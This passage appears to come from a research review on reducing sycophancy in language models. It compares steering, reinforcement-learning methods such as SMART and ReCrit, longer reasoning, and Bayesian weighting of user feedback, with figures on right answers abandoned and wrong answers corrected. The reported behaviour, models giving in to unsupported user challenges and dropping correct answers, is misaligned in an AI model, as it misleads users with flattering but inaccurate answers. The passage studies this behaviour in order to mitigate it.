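Steering can have the same drawback. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, asked Llama 3 8B about both sides of each topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs and whether dogs are better than cats. Steering the model away from agreement cut its agreement from 93% to about 9% on topics where it had tended to agree with both sides. But steering also made it about a fifth less likely to agree with established facts, such as that the Earth is round. A test that used only false claims would have missed this, because the model rarely agreed with those even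 before steering. In one of Lee's experiments, steering cut the share of right answers that Qwen3 4B abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%.

### Training models to tell good challenges from bad

In an early attempt to reduce sycophancy, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, used public language tasks to train models to give the same answers whatever opinion the user expressed. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, later compared this kind of training with other methods, including their own, SMART. SMART searches through many possible chains of reasoning and rewards each step for reducing uncertainty about the correct answer. The table gives their results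 for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Method | Correct answers when the user suggested a wrong one | Correct suggestions accepted after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning on data like that of Wei and colleagues | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers (GRPO) | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

With no remedy, the model answered 56.7% of questions correctly when the user suggested nothing and 11.5% when the user suggested a wrong answer. SMART therefore prevented most of this drop in accuracy, and the model accepted more correct suggestions with SMART than with any other method. Beigi and colleagues did not report how many correct suggestions the untrained model accepted, so it is unclear whether the older kind of fine-tuning reduced that number.

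The correct suggestions in this test contained no evidence. The user wrote "I think the answer is" followed by the correct answer, then added "I am not sure". A model should accept such a suggestion only if it can confirm the answer by its own reasoning. SMART did well with both wrong and correct suggestions, which indicates that it helped models do this, at least in the older models tested.

In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward based on how their answers changed after a challenge. A model earned 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and lost 1 for abandoning a right one. It earned 0.6 for keeping a right answer and lost 0.1 for staying wrong. Keeping a right answer therefore scored 1.6 points more than abandoning it, while correcting a wrong one scored 1.1 more than staying wrong. On a two-option question, a model that maximized this reward would keep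 any answer it thought more than 41% likely to be right (1.1/2.7), so the reward slightly favours holding firm.

Averaged over three sets of science questions, the share of all questions on which Qwen3.5 9B changed a wrong answer to a right one after a challenge rose from 2.78% to 8.11% with the training. The share on which it changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 2.68% to 1.68%. Rewarding only the final answer had raised both shares, to 3.89% and 3.72%.

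The full ReCrit system adds a second model, which reads the candidate answers and picks one. This raised corrections to 13.54% of questions and accuracy after the challenge from 53.0% to 55.6%, the highest of any version. But it also raised abandoned right answers to 4.58%, more than before any training, so the system no longer improved both rates.

ReCrit challenged the model with randomly chosen hostile, neutral or supportive messages, none of which gave the answer. The model therefore learned to recheck its work when challenged, which may not help it weigh evidence it cannot check. Like the penalty on agreement described earlier, the reward requires developers to know the correct answer during training.

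### Time to reason

Letting a model reason before it responds to a challenge can improve both resistance and receptivity without any training. Hussain and Nielbo found that asking models to work through a question first raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 in subjects where the models could usually derive the answer. On difficult science questions and factual recall, reasoning raised one rate but lowered the other, as the other remedies did. Reasoning lets a model check a calculation but not derive a fact such as someone's date of birth.

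Lee found a similar benefit from allowing longer replies to "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

| Model and questions | Longest reply allowed | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
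| Qwen3 8B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3 4B, school science | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3 4B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

Most of the gain came from extra corrections, not from fewer abandoned right answers. But the models gave their first answers without reasoning, so the challenge was also their first chance to reason. A neutral request to work through the question again might have produced many of the same corrections. Even with reasoning, models sometimes gave in to unsupported challenges. With long replies, Qwen3 4B still abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

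*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that general instructions to reason or reflect did not reliably both stop groups of models from misleading another model and preserve useful corrections.

Reasoning that a model has already written can make it keep wrong answers as well as right ones. Huang and Zhang put worked solutions to arithmetic problems into transcripts as if Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written them. When the user objected, a correct solution made the model less likely to abandon a right answer, but a solution with one error also made it more likely to keep the resulting wrong answer. The model still corrected flawed solutions more often than it abandoned correct ones, in 57% versus 6% of replies to one objection that suggested no answer and 38% versus 4% of replies to another. On new problems, it was not clear that correct solutions helped the model keep right answers.

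### Who decides how much a user's word is worth

Another approach is to train models to update by the right amount. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, Qiu and colleagues propose training a model on the predictions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Atwell and colleagues' training for BASIL applies a similar principle to users' opinions. This target favours neither stubbornness nor deference, but someone has to supply an estimate of the user's reliability before Bayes' rule can be applied.

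Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and the user disagrees. If users of the service are right 90% of the time, the model's confidence should fall to 31%, and it should defer to the user. If they are right half the time, its confidence should stay at 80%. Deferring could therefore be sound in a tool for hospital specialists but sycophantic on a public website. A developer who trains one model for both can't choose a single correct weight for user disagreement, but the hospital can verify who its users are and tell the model.

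How much weight a model should give a user's feedback also depends on the subject. Users are usually the best authority on their own symptoms, preferences and plans. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) discusses the view that an AI tutor may properly defer to a teacher's notation and framing. The teacher's authority covers choices such as which symbols a class uses, but it doesn't extend to whether a proof is valid.

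If developers don't choose these weights, training on ratings will set them implicitly, and will tend to give users' words too much weight wherever raters reward agreement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) recommends giving user satisfaction less weight in training when it conflicts with appropriate correction. Developers then have to decide which corrections are appropriate. If they give users' words too little weight, the model will dismiss people who know about a recent event or local rule missing from its training data.

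A model can also keep its answer while admitting more doubt. If an objection lowers its confidence from 80% to 63%, for example, it can say that it is less sure and ask for the user's reasons. Ma, Lee and Xu and their colleagues scored only whether the final answer was right, so a model would get no credit for this in their tests.
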